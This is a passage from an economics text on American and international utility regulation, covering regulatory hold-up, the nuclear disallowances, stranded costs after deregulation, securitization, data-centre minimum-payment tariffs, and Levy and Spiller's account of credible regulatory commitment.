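These premiums are so large because investors have to earn them within the year. If the 20% risk arises only once, when the plant opens, and the plant then earns a return forever, an allowed return of about 10.5% is enough. The argument is therefore strongest for long construction projects, where the risk recurs every year before the plant has earned anything. Guthrie notes that many of the nuclear plants American utilities began in the 1970s were still unfinished in the late 1980s.

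Even a well-meaning regulator would find it difficult to set the right premium. Shares, unlike bonds, have no stated promised return, so someone would have to estimate the chance and size of future disallowances. In one of Kolbe and Tye's examples, a 20% chance of a disallowance lowers a plant's average value to 87% of its cost. If the chance is 50%, a plant that escapes disallowance has to be worth more than one and a half times its cost to compensate investors. The regulator would need to keep allowing the premium long after the danger had passed, when it would look to customers like pure profit, so the promise of a premium would itself be open to hold-up. Kolbe and Tye also considered charging customers a separate insurance fee, or ending the practices that caused the asymmetry.

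They expected that without major changes in regulation, investors would be indefinitely reluctant to fund new utility plant. They thought investors had supplied money in the past because the chance of a serious disallowance had seemed negligible.

### Did the nuclear disallowances frighten other utilities?

U.S. regulators disallowed roughly $19 billion of nuclear costs in the 1980s, which provides some evidence on regulatory hold-up. Thomas Lyon and John Mayo studied these disallowances in *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior* (2005), using data on 132 electric utilities from 1970 to 1991.

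The disallowances have at least three plausible explanations. Regulators may have behaved opportunistically, refusing to pay for plants because the companies had already built them. They may have been punishing bad management, since many of the plants ran far over budget. Or they may have been sharing out the cost of surplus capacity on terms investors had agreed to when they accepted good returns in better years, as in the repeated games of the previous section.

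The explanations have different implications for utilities that had lost nothing themselves. If a regulator has behaved opportunistically towards one company, every other company she regulates should worry about being next and invest less. If she has punished a badly run company, well-run companies have little to fear. If she has kept to an old bargain about surplus capacity, the other companies have learned nothing new. So Lyon and Mayo studied investment by other utilities in the same state after a disallowance.

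Those utilities mostly did not cut back, but companies that were operating owners of nuclear plants under construction did reduce their investment. Lyon and Wilson (2012), in *Capture or contract?*, call this effect a "reputational spillover". A company halfway through building a reactor had the most to fear from opportunism, because it had already sunk a great deal of money and depended on the same commission. But it may also have had cost overruns of its own, which would have given it reason to fear even a commission that was only punishing mismanagement.

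The results are evidence against the view that the disallowances destroyed investors' trust in American regulation, but they do not show that regulators treated the nuclear companies fairly. A utility with no reactor could reasonably conclude that its commission would hold up nuclear investors but not others. It may also have had few projects to cancel, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than before. Nor can the test distinguish punishment from risk-sharing, since neither should deter other utilities from investing.

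### When states took over from cities

Lyon and Wilson tested the protective view of regulation on an earlier period. Early American electric companies, like gas and water companies, operated under city franchises. Some cities threatened to let in a competitor unless the company paid bribes, and many states let cities set rates on their own once a franchise expired. Massachusetts created a state regulator in 1887. New York, Wisconsin and Georgia followed in the 1900s, and 22 more states adopted state regulation between 1911 and 1915.

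The economist Gregg Jarrell had found in 1978 that electricity prices fell more slowly in the states that switched early, which he took as a sign that the companies had captured the new commissions. But prices might also have stayed up because the commissions protected investors from city politicians. Lyon and Wilson distinguished between the two explanations by looking at investment. Companies should have built more generating capacity if commissions protected investors, but less if commissions helped them use their monopoly power, because higher prices would have reduced sales and the capacity they needed.

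They used census data collected every five years from 1902 to 1937 and measured investment as growth in each state's privately owned generating capacity. They adjusted for urban population growth, manufacturing, how heavily companies used their existing plant, and how much capacity the state already had per urban resident. The last adjustment matters because growth slows once most of a network exists, and states with more capacity tended to switch earlier.

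In a comparison of each state with itself over time, state regulation lowered capacity growth by about 46 percentage points per five-year period. In states without it, capacity grew by about 120% per period. The estimated reduction was significant only at the 10% level, and a simpler comparison that did not adjust for lasting differences between states showed almost no effect. When the effect was allowed to vary with population growth, it was significant at the 5% level and concentrated in fast-growing states. California would have had an estimated 195% more capacity in 1937 without state regulation, and New Hampshire only 2% more.

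These estimates are surprisingly large, and California's should not be taken literally because it compounds an uncertain effect over many years. Capacity might also have grown more slowly because state regulation made it easier for one large station to serve several towns, and a joint system needs less spare plant than separate ones. But Lyon and Wilson found that output also grew more slowly, which sharing power stations would not by itself explain. Their results make it hard to argue that state commissions raised investment, and they fit Jarrell's account of capture better than the alternative.

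Lyon and Wilson's study is a weaker test of fair-return law, because *Smyth v. Ames* was in force throughout the period and the Constitution bound cities as well as states. They measured what happened when a different body set the rates under much the same legal minimum.

### Returns above the cost of capital

Commissions still seem to favour companies, judging by the excess returns that Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found. To measure the excess, they estimated the return that shareholders require, called the cost of equity, with the *capital asset pricing model*, a formula that many regulators use themselves:

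cost of equity = risk-free rate + β × market risk premium

β measures how strongly a company's shares move with the stock market, and the market risk premium is the extra return investors require for holding shares in general. If government bonds pay 4%, β is 0.6 and the premium is 5%, shareholders need 7%. There is plenty of room to argue over β and the premium. With Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's central assumptions, allowed returns were generally 2 to 5 percentage points above the cost of equity over the past three decades. With the assumptions most favourable to the companies, the gap was still 0.5 to 2 points. Across their cases, the extra cost to customers averaged between $3 billion and $11 billion a year.

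Kolbe and Tye's argument could justify the premium, since allowed returns have to exceed the cost of capital when investors face disallowances. But the risk would have to be very large. Suppose shareholders need 7% and the regulator allows 10%. By the one-year formula, the extra three percentage points compensate them for losing an average of 2.7% of their money every year, which would add up to more than half of it over thirty years. Heavy disallowances were mostly confined to one kind of plant in the 1980s. Since then, the gap between allowed returns and government bond yields has widened, while utilities' credit ratings have changed little. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis also found that returns were about 0.3 percentage points lower when a case went to a full decision instead of a settlement. This is only a correlation, but it would be odd if the premium only compensated investors for risk.

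The shortage of investment that Kolbe and Tye feared also did not appear in the wires business, where major utilities' yearly capital spending more than doubled in real terms between 1997 and 2017.

The evidence from both periods contradicts what we would expect if fair-return law mainly protected investors from hold-up, which is that stronger commissions would have brought more investment and that investors who felt safe would have accepted returns close to the cost of capital. But these findings are about commissions, and courts only set a floor under commissions' decisions. In the network example, cutting revenue from 160 to 80 would leave the owner earning 2% on its investment. A court applying *Hope* would almost certainly reject that cut, but would probably allow a cut to 155. A regulator who knows this will not try the larger cut, so the floor can be valuable to investors even if it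 never comes up in a rate case.

The law probably protects American investors from the worst kind of hold-up. Above the legal minimum, their return depends on how well they bargain with the commission, and in recent decades they seem to have bargained better than their customers.

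## Stranded assets and who pays for them

Fair-return law limits how far a regulator can cut a utility's prices, but it does not stop the state from letting customers buy elsewhere. In the 1990s American governments opened electricity generation and local telephone service to competition. The former monopolies said this would leave them with *stranded assets*, assets whose cost they could no longer recover because policy, technology or demand had changed. They asked for compensation, and the sums were large enough to start a long argument about what the state had promised them.

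### How competition stranded power stations

For most of the twentieth century, a single company in each area generated, carried and sold the electricity. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA) made utilities buy power from certain independent producers if it cost less than generating their own. State regulators estimated the utilities' generating cost, often on the assumption that fuel would keep getting more expensive. Fuel prices fell instead, and small gas-fired plants became cheaper to build and run than many utilities' own stations. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 then let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) order utilities to carry rival producers' power over their lines to wholesale buyers. California and other states planned to let households and businesses choose among producers too.

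In *Stranded Costs, Takings, and the Law and Economics of Implicit Contracts*, Brennan and Boyd (1996) sort the resulting losses into four kinds. Some utilities had old power stations that cost more than new ones. Many had long-term contracts to buy expensive power, most of them signed because of PURPA. Others had built generators, mainly nuclear, that they did not use. Utilities had also spent money on energy conservation instead of new plants, and regulators had let them charge that spending to the generating business.

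These costs had to be estimated, because they depended on what electricity would sell for once the market opened. Analysts forecast that price and compared the revenue it would bring with the revenue utilities would have earned under regulation. Suppose a power station cost 1,000 and sells 4 units a year at a regulated price of 50, with running costs of 25 a unit. It earns 100 a year above its running costs, which is worth 1,000 at a 10% discount rate. If the forecast market price is 40, the station would earn 60 a year and be worth 600, so 400 is stranded. Raising the forecast by one-eighth, to 45, halves the stranded cost to 200.

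Estimates of stranded costs varied widely. The analysts Eric Hirst and Lester Baxter put the national total between $34 billion and $210 billion, depending on their assumptions. Michaels reports in *Stranded Investments, Stranded Intellectuals* that utilities' own estimates ranged from $100 billion to $300 billion, when shareholders' equity in the whole industry was about $175 billion.

### Order 888 and the state settlements

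In April 1996 FERC issued Order 888, which required utilities to open their transmission lines to other producers on the same terms they gave themselves. If a wholesale customer left for another supplier, the utility could charge it for stranded costs that were "legitimate, prudent and verifiable". FERC based the charge on lost revenue:

charge = (R − M) × L

A departing customer owed the difference between what it had been paying each year and what the utility could get for the same power on the market, multiplied by the number of years the utility could reasonably have expected to keep the customer. If a town had been paying $10 million a year for power now worth $7 million, and the utility could reasonably have expected to keep it for another five years, the town would owe $15 million. For contracts signed after July 11, 1994, the utility could recover stranded costs only if the contract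 explicitly provided for it.

FERC estimated that only about 9% of the stranded assets came under its jurisdiction, so Order 888 dealt with a small part of the problem. State commissions had to settle the rest, and their initial positions differed widely. California's commission announced that utilities could recover all their unavoidable stranded costs, though with a lower return, through a charge that customers would pay whichever supplier they chose. New Hampshire's commission proposed that shareholders bear half of the stranded costs. In Pennsylvania, a 1998 settlement let PECO Energy, which serves Philadelphia, recover about $5.3 billion over twelve years.

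California's plan for repaying stranded costs went badly wrong because it depended on a price forecast, as the original investments had. A 1996 state law froze retail prices and let the utilities put whatever was left after buying power towards their stranded costs. If the frozen price left 6 cents for power that cost 3, the utility kept 3 cents. But in 2000 wholesale prices rose far above what the frozen price could cover, and the utilities lost money on every unit they sold. Pacific Gas and Electric, the largest of them, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001.

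### Had the state promised a monopoly?

Sidak and Spulber (1996) made the fullest case for compensation in *Deregulatory Takings and Breach of the Regulatory Contract*. They treat the regulatory compact as a real contract, even though no single document contains it, and argue that the state's obligations included keeping competitors out. Investors put money into assets with no other use because they expected the state to meet those obligations. If the state lets rivals in but leaves the company with its old duties, it has broken the contract. They argue that even without a contract, the state has taken private property for public use, and that either way it owes investors their lost earnings.

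The duties matter to this argument because new entrants do not share them. A regulator may have told the old company to charge city businesses more than cost so that rural homes can pay less. Rivals will compete for the businesses, and the company will be left with the homes. Sidak and Spulber also use the bargain to limit their claim. A farmer who loses a price support would have no case, because he took on no duties in exchange.

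Hovenkamp replies in *The Takings Clause and Improvident Regulatory Bargains* that American courts had been rejecting implied promises of this kind since 1837. In 1785 Massachusetts chartered a company to build a toll bridge over the Charles River. The charter fixed the tolls but did not rule out other bridges. In 1828 the state chartered a second bridge close by, which was to become free within six years. The owners of the first bridge sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that "in grants by the public, nothing passes by implication". The Court did enforce a New York charter that explicitly forbade rival bridges within two miles. Investors therefore knew that any protection from competition had to be written into the charter. In 1939 the Court applied the same rule to electric companies that had complained about competition from the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority.

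Hovenkamp also points out that states often imposed price controls on existing businesses, as Illinois did with the grain warehouse in *Munn*. Those owners could not have invested in reliance on a bargain that nobody had yet offered them. This is a good objection to the idea that regulation always rests on a contract, but it is weaker against a utility that built a power station in 1975, under exclusive territories that had been in place for decades.

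The best support for the utilities came from *United States v. Winstar Corp.*, which the Supreme Court decided in July 1996. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting them count an accounting item called goodwill towards the capital that banks must hold. Congress ended this practice in 1989, and regulators soon seized two of the three banks that later sued. The Court held that the government had to pay damages because, although Congress was free to change the law, the government had contracted to bear the cost if it did.

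*Winstar* shows how a state can keep its power to legislate and still give investors a promise worth having, but it is doubtful that the case helps utilities. The law professor Thomas Merrill, who was consulting for AT&T's side of the dispute, noted that the promise to the savings banks had been recent and well understood, and that the government had clearly broken it. The banks could produce documents about specific deals, while the utilities had statutes, rate orders and hearing records that didn't mention compensation for losses from competition.

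### What the contract would have said

Because the franchises had no terms on competition, Brennan and Boyd ask what a utility and its regulator would have agreed to if they had considered it. Courts sometimes fill gaps in private contracts this way. An efficient contract assigns a risk to the party that can adapt to it or insure against it at the lowest cost, or to the party that can affect how likely the bad outcome is.

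A promise to keep out competitors would not have been an obvious term of the supposed bargain between utilities and state commissions. Contracts that bind a customer to one supplier usually have some further purpose, such as protecting an investment made specially for that customer. Most firms live with the risk that someone will invent a cheaper way to do what they do. Utilities probably knew more than regulators about where generating technology was heading, which is a reason for them to bear that risk. It is less clear who could better predict a change in policy, since much of the push for competition came from the federal government rather than the state commissions.

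Brennan and Boyd support compensation for some costs but not others. The case is strong for investments made before about 1978, when they think competition became a serious possibility, because regulators might not have let utilities raise their returns once the risk appeared. It is also strong for the expensive power that PURPA forced utilities to buy. It is weaker for power stations that utilities chose to build after 1978, at returns they accepted without asking for protection.

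Much of the nuclear spending falls into the weaker category. According to Michaels, almost all the stranded nuclear investment came from 34 plants that entered service after 1984. Their owners started them, or decided to finish them, after demand growth had slowed. Other utilities responded to the slowdown by canceling 108,000 megawatts of planned capacity between 1974 and 1981, of which 81,000 was nuclear. The industry's spare capacity was above 30% in every year from 1975 to 1988, although engineers recommended about 20%. Because so many utilities were able to cancel plants, one that says its regulator made it build a reactor has to explain why it could not do the same.

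Sidak and Spulber answer that commissions had already found these investments prudent, so they could not reopen the question just because the market had changed. But Hovenkamp observes that some prudent investments will fail. After *Duquesne*, which let Pennsylvania exclude the cost of prudent but unused plants from rates, utilities could hardly treat a finding of prudence as a guarantee of recovering their costs.

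### Had investors already been paid for the risk?

The economist Irwin Stelzer argued that investors had always known regulators were fickle and had demanded higher returns because of it. If so, compensation for stranded assets would pay them twice. Michaels reports that between 1977 and 1991, shareholders in a sample of 81 utilities earned 13.3% a year, including capital gains, compared with 13.2% for shareholders in large unregulated industrial companies. Utility shares were also much less risky. Their β averaged about 0.6 after the war and fell to about 0.4 after 1974.

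Sidak and Spulber reply that investors could not have priced in the arrival of competition because nobody expected it. Investors could infer from the disallowances of the 1980s that regulation would be stricter, but not that the state would let in competitors. Sidak and Spulber add that if regulators had wanted investors to give up any claim to compensation, they would have had to pay investors the claim's full expected value in advance. A payment that large would have shown up in rate cases, and they see little evidence of one.

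The size of the premium depends on how likely investors thought the loss was. If they needed a 10% return and saw a 2% chance each year that competition would wipe out half their investment, they would expect to lose 1% a year, and an allowed return of about 11.1% would have compensated them. A premium of about 1.1 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. Michaels's figures are consistent with one, because shares with such a low β should have earned clearly less than the market.

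However, the figures do not settle the matter, because they stop in 1991, before the losses, and any investment with a small chance of a large loss looks profitable until the loss happens. Regulators may also have been generous for other reasons, or shareholders may have gained from falling interest rates. The figures do undermine the claim that utility investors had accepted low returns in exchange for safety, since investors seem to have had both safety and ordinary returns.

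In April 1994, when California announced that it would consider letting retail customers choose their supplier, the state's three big private utilities lost $4.4 billion in market value, or roughly 20%. Sidak and Spulber treat such falls as a measure of what the state had taken. Hovenkamp replies that shareholders who expected compensation would have had no reason to sell, so they must have known that none was due. But investors may well believe that a state owes them money and doubt that it will pay. If they feared a loss of $8.8 billion and gave themselves an even chance of full compensation, the shares would have fallen by $4.4 billion.

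### How much, and when to measure it

Sidak and Spulber would set compensation at the difference between what the company expected to earn under regulation and what it could expect to earn under competition, discounted to the present. They want courts to calculate this amount when the state announces the change, because by the time the change takes effect, other events will have moved the share price and many of the original shareholders will have sold.

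Another proposal would let a company recover its losses by charging rivals for the use of its network. Under the *efficient component-pricing rule*, a rival pays the cost of giving it access plus the profit the network owner loses on the customer. Suppose the owner sells a telephone line for 30 a month. The line costs 12, billing and marketing cost 6, and the remaining 12 helps pay for past investment. The owner would charge a rival 24, which covers the 12 cost of the line and the 12 it no longer earns from the customer. A rival that spends 5 on billing and marketing can sell at 29 and win the customer, but one that spends 7 would have to charge 31. The owner earns 12 whether or not it keeps the customer, so it has no reason to obstruct the rival.

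The drawback is that the rule takes the original price as given. If the 30 includes the cost of a plant that nobody needed, customers keep paying for it after they switch. Michaels makes this objection for electricity and adds that a competitive market would have written down the nuclear plants long before.

Hovenkamp would wait to see what the assets turn out to be worth before setting compensation, just as a landlord whose tenant breaks a lease can claim only the rent he fails to recover from the next tenant. By 1998, power stations that utilities had expected to be stranded were selling for more than their book value, in one Massachusetts sale for six times as much. The stations that sold may have been the best ones, so these prices don't show that the whole industry's losses were imaginary. But a state that compensated utilities based on the early forecasts could easily have paid for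 losses that never happened and given the old companies an advantage over new ones.

### Local telephones and *Verizon v. FCC*

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors. In Virginia, GTE asked to charge $36 a month for each line between its exchange and a customer's home. The state commission set the price at $19.16, about $200 a year less per line, and GTE sued. In *Deregulatory Takings and Breach of the Regulatory Contract* (Morrison, Merrill and Powell, 1997), a panel discussion that covers both sides of the dispute, GTE's lawyer, Lewis Powell, said the company had invested billions on the understanding that it would recover its actual costs, and that it also had to maintain the network and serve unprofitable customers.

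Merrill doubted that much telephone plant would be stranded. A line rented to a competitor is still used and still earns money. Demand was growing quickly because of the internet, and the Act let the regional Bell companies into long-distance service in exchange for opening their local networks. He thought the government should introduce the new prices and pay compensation later if they denied companies a competitive return, much as it builds a road first and settles with the landowner afterwards. That would avoid paying for losses that never occurred. But investors would have to trust a court to compensate them fully years later, and a company that doubts this will spend less on its network in the meantime.

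In *Verizon Communications v. FCC* (2002), the Supreme Court reviewed the method for setting these lease prices. The Federal Communications Commission had told states to base them on the cost of providing each part of the network with the most efficient technology currently available, while keeping the company's existing exchange sites. If a company had spent 1,000 on a line it could now build for 600, the lease price would be based on 600. The companies argued that this betrayed investors who had expected to recover what they had actually spent.

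The Court upheld the method. The companies had not shown that any particular price was confiscatory, and the Constitution protects them more against unfair prices than against the methods used to set them. The government had not switched methods either, because no market for leasing parts of a network existed before 1996. The justices found no promise that prices would always be based on past costs, and thought attentive investors should have known that the old approach might not last.

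A telephone company could still go to court over specific prices that left it without a fair return, and a company with an explicit contract could still rely on *Winstar*. Little support remained for the broader claim that investors have a constitutional right to the earnings they expected under monopoly. The 2002 decision did not determine what states owed electric utilities, but many states had already settled with them by then.

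### Paying for stranded costs anyway

States had practical reasons to pay even if they owed nothing, including the effect on future investors. Sidak and Spulber warn that if new entrants succeed in blocking compensation, they will not be able to trust the regulator either. Michaels replies that a higher cost of capital is normal in a competitive industry, and that nobody proposes to turn other industries into regulated monopolies to make borrowing cheaper. His reply works for generators, which no longer need the regulator to set their prices, but not for the wires, which remained monopolies with regulated prices.

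Brennan and Boyd suggest a more political reason for compensating utilities. The utilities had enough influence to block reform, and compensation gave them less reason to use it. In their model, the more powerful the losers are, the more the state should pay them. This may get a good reform passed, but it also rewards companies for being able to obstruct it.

### Bonds repaid from a fixed charge

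A state that decides to compensate a utility for a useless power station still has to make its promise believable, because customers will be repaying the cost for decades. Many states have used *securitization*. The legislature authorizes a special charge on every customer who uses the local wires, and the commission approves it in an order that it cannot later revoke. The utility sells the right to the charge to a separate company, which issues bonds to fund the purchase and repays them from the charge. The state pledges not to reduce the charge, and the commission has to raise it if electricity sales fall so that the bondholders still receive their money.

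Suppose 1,000 of a closed plant's cost is still unrecovered. If the utility collects it over twenty years at an ordinary return of 10%, customers pay about 117 a year. If the utility instead raises the 1,000 by issuing bonds at 5%, which customers repay over the same period, customers pay about 80 a year. They save partly because bondholders face much less risk that a later regulator will change the terms. The rest of the saving comes from shareholders, who give up twenty years of profit on the plant. In exchange, shareholders get the 1,000 immediately, so a later regulator can't stop them from recovering it.

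Securitization avoids the argument over implied contracts by putting the state's promise in writing. In *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977), the Supreme Court struck down a state's repeal of a written promise to bondholders, so a legislature that reneged on a securitization pledge would probably lose in court, and it would also damage its credit. But the state cannot easily reverse the decision when it should. If a plant that looked worthless turns out to be valuable, customers still have to repay the bonds.

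New Mexico has tried both a compromise and securitization at the same coal plant. Public Service Company of New Mexico (PNM) closed two of the four units at its San Juan Generating Station in 2017, under a settlement that let it recover only half of their remaining book value. In 2019 the state passed the Energy Transition Act with PNM's support. The Act let PNM recover its remaining investment in full through bonds if it closed the rest of the plant. The commission approved up to $361 million in bonds in 2020, including money for laid-off workers and the surrounding community. Opponents argued that the Act took away the commission's power to protect customers, but the state's supreme court upheld the commission's order in 2022.

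The plant closed that September, but PNM did not sell the bonds until November 2023. In the meantime, it wanted to keep charging customers for the plant under its old rates. The commission ordered it to give them credits instead, and the two sides went back to court before settling. The bonds have terms of up to about 25 years, so customers in 2026 are still near the start of the repayments. The Act secured the utility's support for closing a coal plant early, which is consistent with Brennan and Boyd's argument, but the utility was not fully protected until investors had bought the bonds.

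### Minimum payments from data centres

The growth of artificial intelligence has led some regulators to consider stranded costs before construction instead of after it. A single data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and the utility may have to build lines, substations and sometimes power stations to supply it. If the developer then cancels the project or uses less power than it asked for, the utility's other customers could end up paying. Several state commissions now make large customers commit to minimum payments before the utility builds. The commissions approved the terms below in 2025.

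| Utility | Size at which the rules apply | Length of commitment | Minimum payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana Michigan Power | 70 megawatts at one site | 12 years, after up to 5 years of building up demand | 80% of reserved capacity |
| AEP Ohio | More than 25 megawatts | Up to 12 years, including 4 years of building up demand | 85% of reserved capacity |
| Dominion Energy Virginia, from 2027 | 25 megawatts | 14 years, including up to 4 years of building up demand | 85% for wires, 60% for generation |

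Under the Ohio terms, a data centre that reserves 100 megawatts but uses only 40 pays for 85. Its owner must also show that it can afford the commitment, and must pay a fee if it leaves early. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had backed a rival proposal, and the industry objected to rules that singled out data centres among large users.

These data-centre contracts state in writing who pays if the customer leaves, a protection that the utilities of the 1990s lacked. They still leave some of the risk with everyone else. Suppose a utility spends 1,000 on equipment that it will write off evenly over thirty years. After twelve years it has recovered 400. If the data centre closes then and nobody else wants the capacity, the remaining 600 is stranded. A longer commitment would reduce this amount, but it might also drive away developers who do not know how much computing they will need in the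 2040s. The contract also protects the utility only if the company that signed it can pay, so a utility dealing with a newly formed subsidiary needs a deposit or a guarantee from the subsidiary's parent company.

This arrangement commits the AI company and protects the utility and its other customers, but it does not give the company a fixed price in return. Once the company has built its data centre, it has a large sunk investment, and the commission can still change what the company pays for each unit of electricity or reserved capacity.

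## Levy and Spiller's account of credible regulation

American utility investors can ask a court to overrule a state commission. Many of the countries that began selling their telephone and electricity companies around 1990 could not offer this protection because their judges tended to defer to the government, but some of them still found private investors. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that very different regulatory procedures could work, as long as something restrained arbitrary action by the government. Which restraints work depends on a country's political institutions, so a law that protects investors in one country may give them no protection in another.

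### What a country has to work with

Levy and Spiller call these institutions a country's *institutional endowment*. Cherry, in *An Institutional Perspective on Assessing Real Options Values in Telecommunications Cost Models*, lists its five elements, which she takes from their 1996 book. The legislature and executive determine how easily a new government can rewrite a utility law, and the courts determine whether anyone can make the government obey it. Customs and informal norms may restrain officials even where no court would. The balance among competing social interests, including their ideologies, affects how much a politician gains by cutting telephone bills. The last element is administrative capability, such as whether the civil service can audit a company's costs.

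A government that wants to attract investors this year has to take most of its endowment as given. It can choose its *regulatory governance*, the rules that limit a regulator's discretion and settle disputes about those limits. It can also choose its *regulatory incentives*, the rules on prices, subsidies, entry and interconnection between networks. For example, a five-year cap on telephone prices is an incentive, while the rule on who may change the cap before it expires is part of governance.

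Levy and Spiller argue that incentives start to matter only once governance is in place. Suppose the network owner in the earlier example has a five-year price cap and could spend 50 on equipment that lowers its running costs from 60 to 40 a year. Keeping the saving of 20 a year for five years is worth about 76 at a 10% discount rate, so the owner buys the equipment. But if the owner has the same cap and there is a one in four chance each year that the regulator will lower it and take the rest of the saving, the expected gain is worth only about 37, and the owner keeps the old equipment.

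Incentives can also undermine governance, because politicians have more to gain from breaking a promise of very generous prices. Jamaica's telephone licence combined a high assured return with a long monopoly, and Spiller thought this might tempt a future government to renegotiate it. A country therefore has to consider prices while it designs its governance.

### Three restraints

In Cherry's summary, Levy and Spiller argue that a credible regime needs limits on the regulator's discretion, limits on changing the regulatory system, and institutions that enforce both. The network example shows why all three are needed. The owner needs revenue of 160 a year but will keep running the network for anything above 80. A law that sets revenue at 160 limits the regulator's discretion, but a government with a majority in parliament can amend the figure to 81. If the constitution prevents the amendment,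 the regulator can still ignore the law and order 81 unless a court stops her. A court has little to enforce if the law requires only reasonable prices, unless judges have developed their own standard, as American judges did.

Limits on changing the regulatory system can be informal. Under Japan's long-ruling Liberal Democratic Party, decisions went through party committees that tried to build a consensus among interested groups. Spiller and Tommasi think this gave utilities substantial protection until the party's dominance collapsed.

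### Matching the rules to the institutions

*Regulation, institutions, and commitment in telecommunications*, a World Bank paper, describes a tension between committing to stable rules and responding to changing circumstances. How a country can resolve it depends on its institutional endowment. A government could identify its options by asking the questions below in order, because the later options are generally less flexible or less reliable.

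| Question | If so, investors can rely on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Will courts review the regulator's decisions, and would the government find it hard to overrule them? | A regulator with broad powers who must follow fair procedures | Delay and litigation |
| Will courts enforce contracts against the government? | A detailed licence | The company can block useful changes |
| Is power divided enough that laws are hard to repeal? | A detailed statute | Outdated rules stay in force |
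| Can someone outside the country enforce the promise? | A treaty or guarantee | The government gives up some control over disputes |
| None of these | Public ownership, or prices high enough to repay investors quickly | Politicians can still hold down a public company's prices, and voters may not tolerate high private ones |

The United States fits the top row. Its Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to announce proposed rules and consider comments from everyone affected, and courts can review the result. An agency can respond to a new technology without the company's consent, but the procedures give affected companies time to lobby legislators to block the change.

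Britain could not simply copy this system. One party usually controls both the government and Parliament, so ministers who dislike a court ruling can change the law. Spiller and Tommasi argue that judges are bolder where power is divided, because they know no single party can easily reverse their rulings or punish them. If Spiller and Tommasi are right, the answers to the questions in the table are linked, and a country with a divided legislature is more likely to have independent courts too.

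Strong constitutional protection can make regulation less efficient. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, for example, rivals could lease local telephone lines and wait to see how demand developed before building their own. This option is worth something, but economists could not agree how much to charge for it. Cherry advised regulators to err on the high side when setting the lease price, because if it was too low, the network owner could claim that the state had taken its property, and this constitutional claim would override the rights that the Act gave to competitors and customers. Too high a price might lead competitors to overpay or build lines that cost more than the existing ones, but it would not put anyone's constitutional rights at stake.

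Her advice would protect investment, but customers would pay for the error every time. *Verizon v. FCC* later suggested that the legal danger was smaller than she feared. In *Institutional endowment as foundation for regulatory performance and regime transitions*, Cherry and Wildman (1999) argue more broadly that the Constitution limits what regulators can do to improve efficiency but also makes their promises more believable.

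### Licences and statutes

Britain put its price caps in the companies' licences. Such a licence works like a contract, so the government cannot change it without the company's consent, and a newly elected party inherits it. This protects investors only if the licence is detailed and the courts treat it as a contract. American operating licences mostly deal with land rights and service boundaries, so they would give investors little protection against a price cut.

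The company's veto over licence changes can be expensive. Suppose a licence gives a company the exclusive right to provide all telephone service, and then mobile phones arrive. Opening the mobile market would be worth 100 a year to customers and cost the company 30. A regulator with broad powers could open it without the company's consent. Under the licence, the government has to offer the company at least 30 a year, and the company can hold out for nearly 100. Jamaica needed long negotiations before its telephone monopoly agreed in 1999 to admit mobile competitors. Britain reduced this problem by letting the regulator change a licence against the company's wishes if the Competition Commission, a separate public body, agreed.

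A detailed statute has a similar drawback, since legislators must set numbers that will later be wrong. Chile's 1982 electricity law set a real return of 10% for calculating retail prices. On a network that cost 1,000, customers would pay 40 a year too much if investors later needed only 6%. If investors later needed 13%, the company would fall 30 a year short and have no reason to expand. Spiller and Tommasi explain that a country might accept this because a judge can easily check whether the return is 10%, but may not be able to check whether it is right for current economic conditions. A rule that adjusts to those conditions is therefore hard to enforce, even if everyone would prefer it.

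A statute also has to last beyond the next election. Spiller concluded from his case studies that a temporary period of political agreement gives an unstable country an unusual chance to make a credible commitment. Presumably this is because legislators can pass a law while they agree, and their later disagreements make it hard to repeal.

### Without reliable courts or durable laws

If the government can override both its courts and its own laws, investors may still trust a foreign tribunal, particularly if their home country has an investment treaty with that government. Levy and Spiller conclude that public ownership may be the only feasible alternative where even a foreign tribunal is unavailable.

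Spiller suggests that the way a government sells a utility can partly make up for weak institutions. The government can spread the shares widely among its citizens, split the monopoly into several companies, or admit competitors. Each increases the number of people who would lose from a price cut, or makes the industry look less like a monopoly. But each also reduces what the main investor will pay, since that investor gets a smaller share or a less profitable company. So a government that sells to the highest bidder may raise more from the sale but see less investment afterward.

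Chile also introduced its new electricity rules while the state still owned the companies, so buyers could see how the rules worked before they invested. This is a sensible precaution, although a government may treat its own companies better than it later treats private ones. It also takes years, which a country in a financial crisis may not have.

### Regulation as a bargain among politicians

The discussion so far has treated the government as a single party that makes a promise to a company. Spiller and Tommasi treat regulation as a bargain among politicians who disagree and take turns in power. Some want to encourage investment, while others want lower prices soon. If they can keep a bargain with one another, regulation can adjust to economic conditions without changing at every election. If they cannot, they have to choose between a rigid rule and a policy that changes with each government.

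To see what the choice depends on, suppose the return that best suits the economy is equally likely to be 8% or 12% in any year. One party always wants 3 percentage points more than this, the other wants 3 points less, and each is equally likely to be in power each year. A party's loss is the square of the gap between the return it wants and the actual return, so a gap of 6 points counts four times as much as a gap of 3. The table gives each party's average loss, both in this case and when the best return varies more, between 6% and 14%.

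| Policy | Economy varies by 2 points either way | Economy varies by 4 points either way |
|---|---|---|
| The parties cooperate, and the return follows the economy | 9 | 9 |
| A law fixes the return at 10% | 13 | 25 |
| The ruling party chooses | 18 | 18 |

Cooperation is always best. If it fails, both parties prefer the fixed law when the economy varies little, and prefer taking turns when it varies a lot. In general, if the parties want returns d points above and below the ideal, and the ideal varies by s points either way, each party loses s² + d² under the fixed law and 2d² when they take turns. The law is better when s is smaller than d. Spiller and Tommasi derive a similar condition, that rigid rules arise when politicians' disagreements are more extreme than the shocks to the economy and technology. They think this describes utilities well, especially in the early years, when the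 main dispute was over who should pay. The table also leaves out investors, who would dislike a return that changes with every election.

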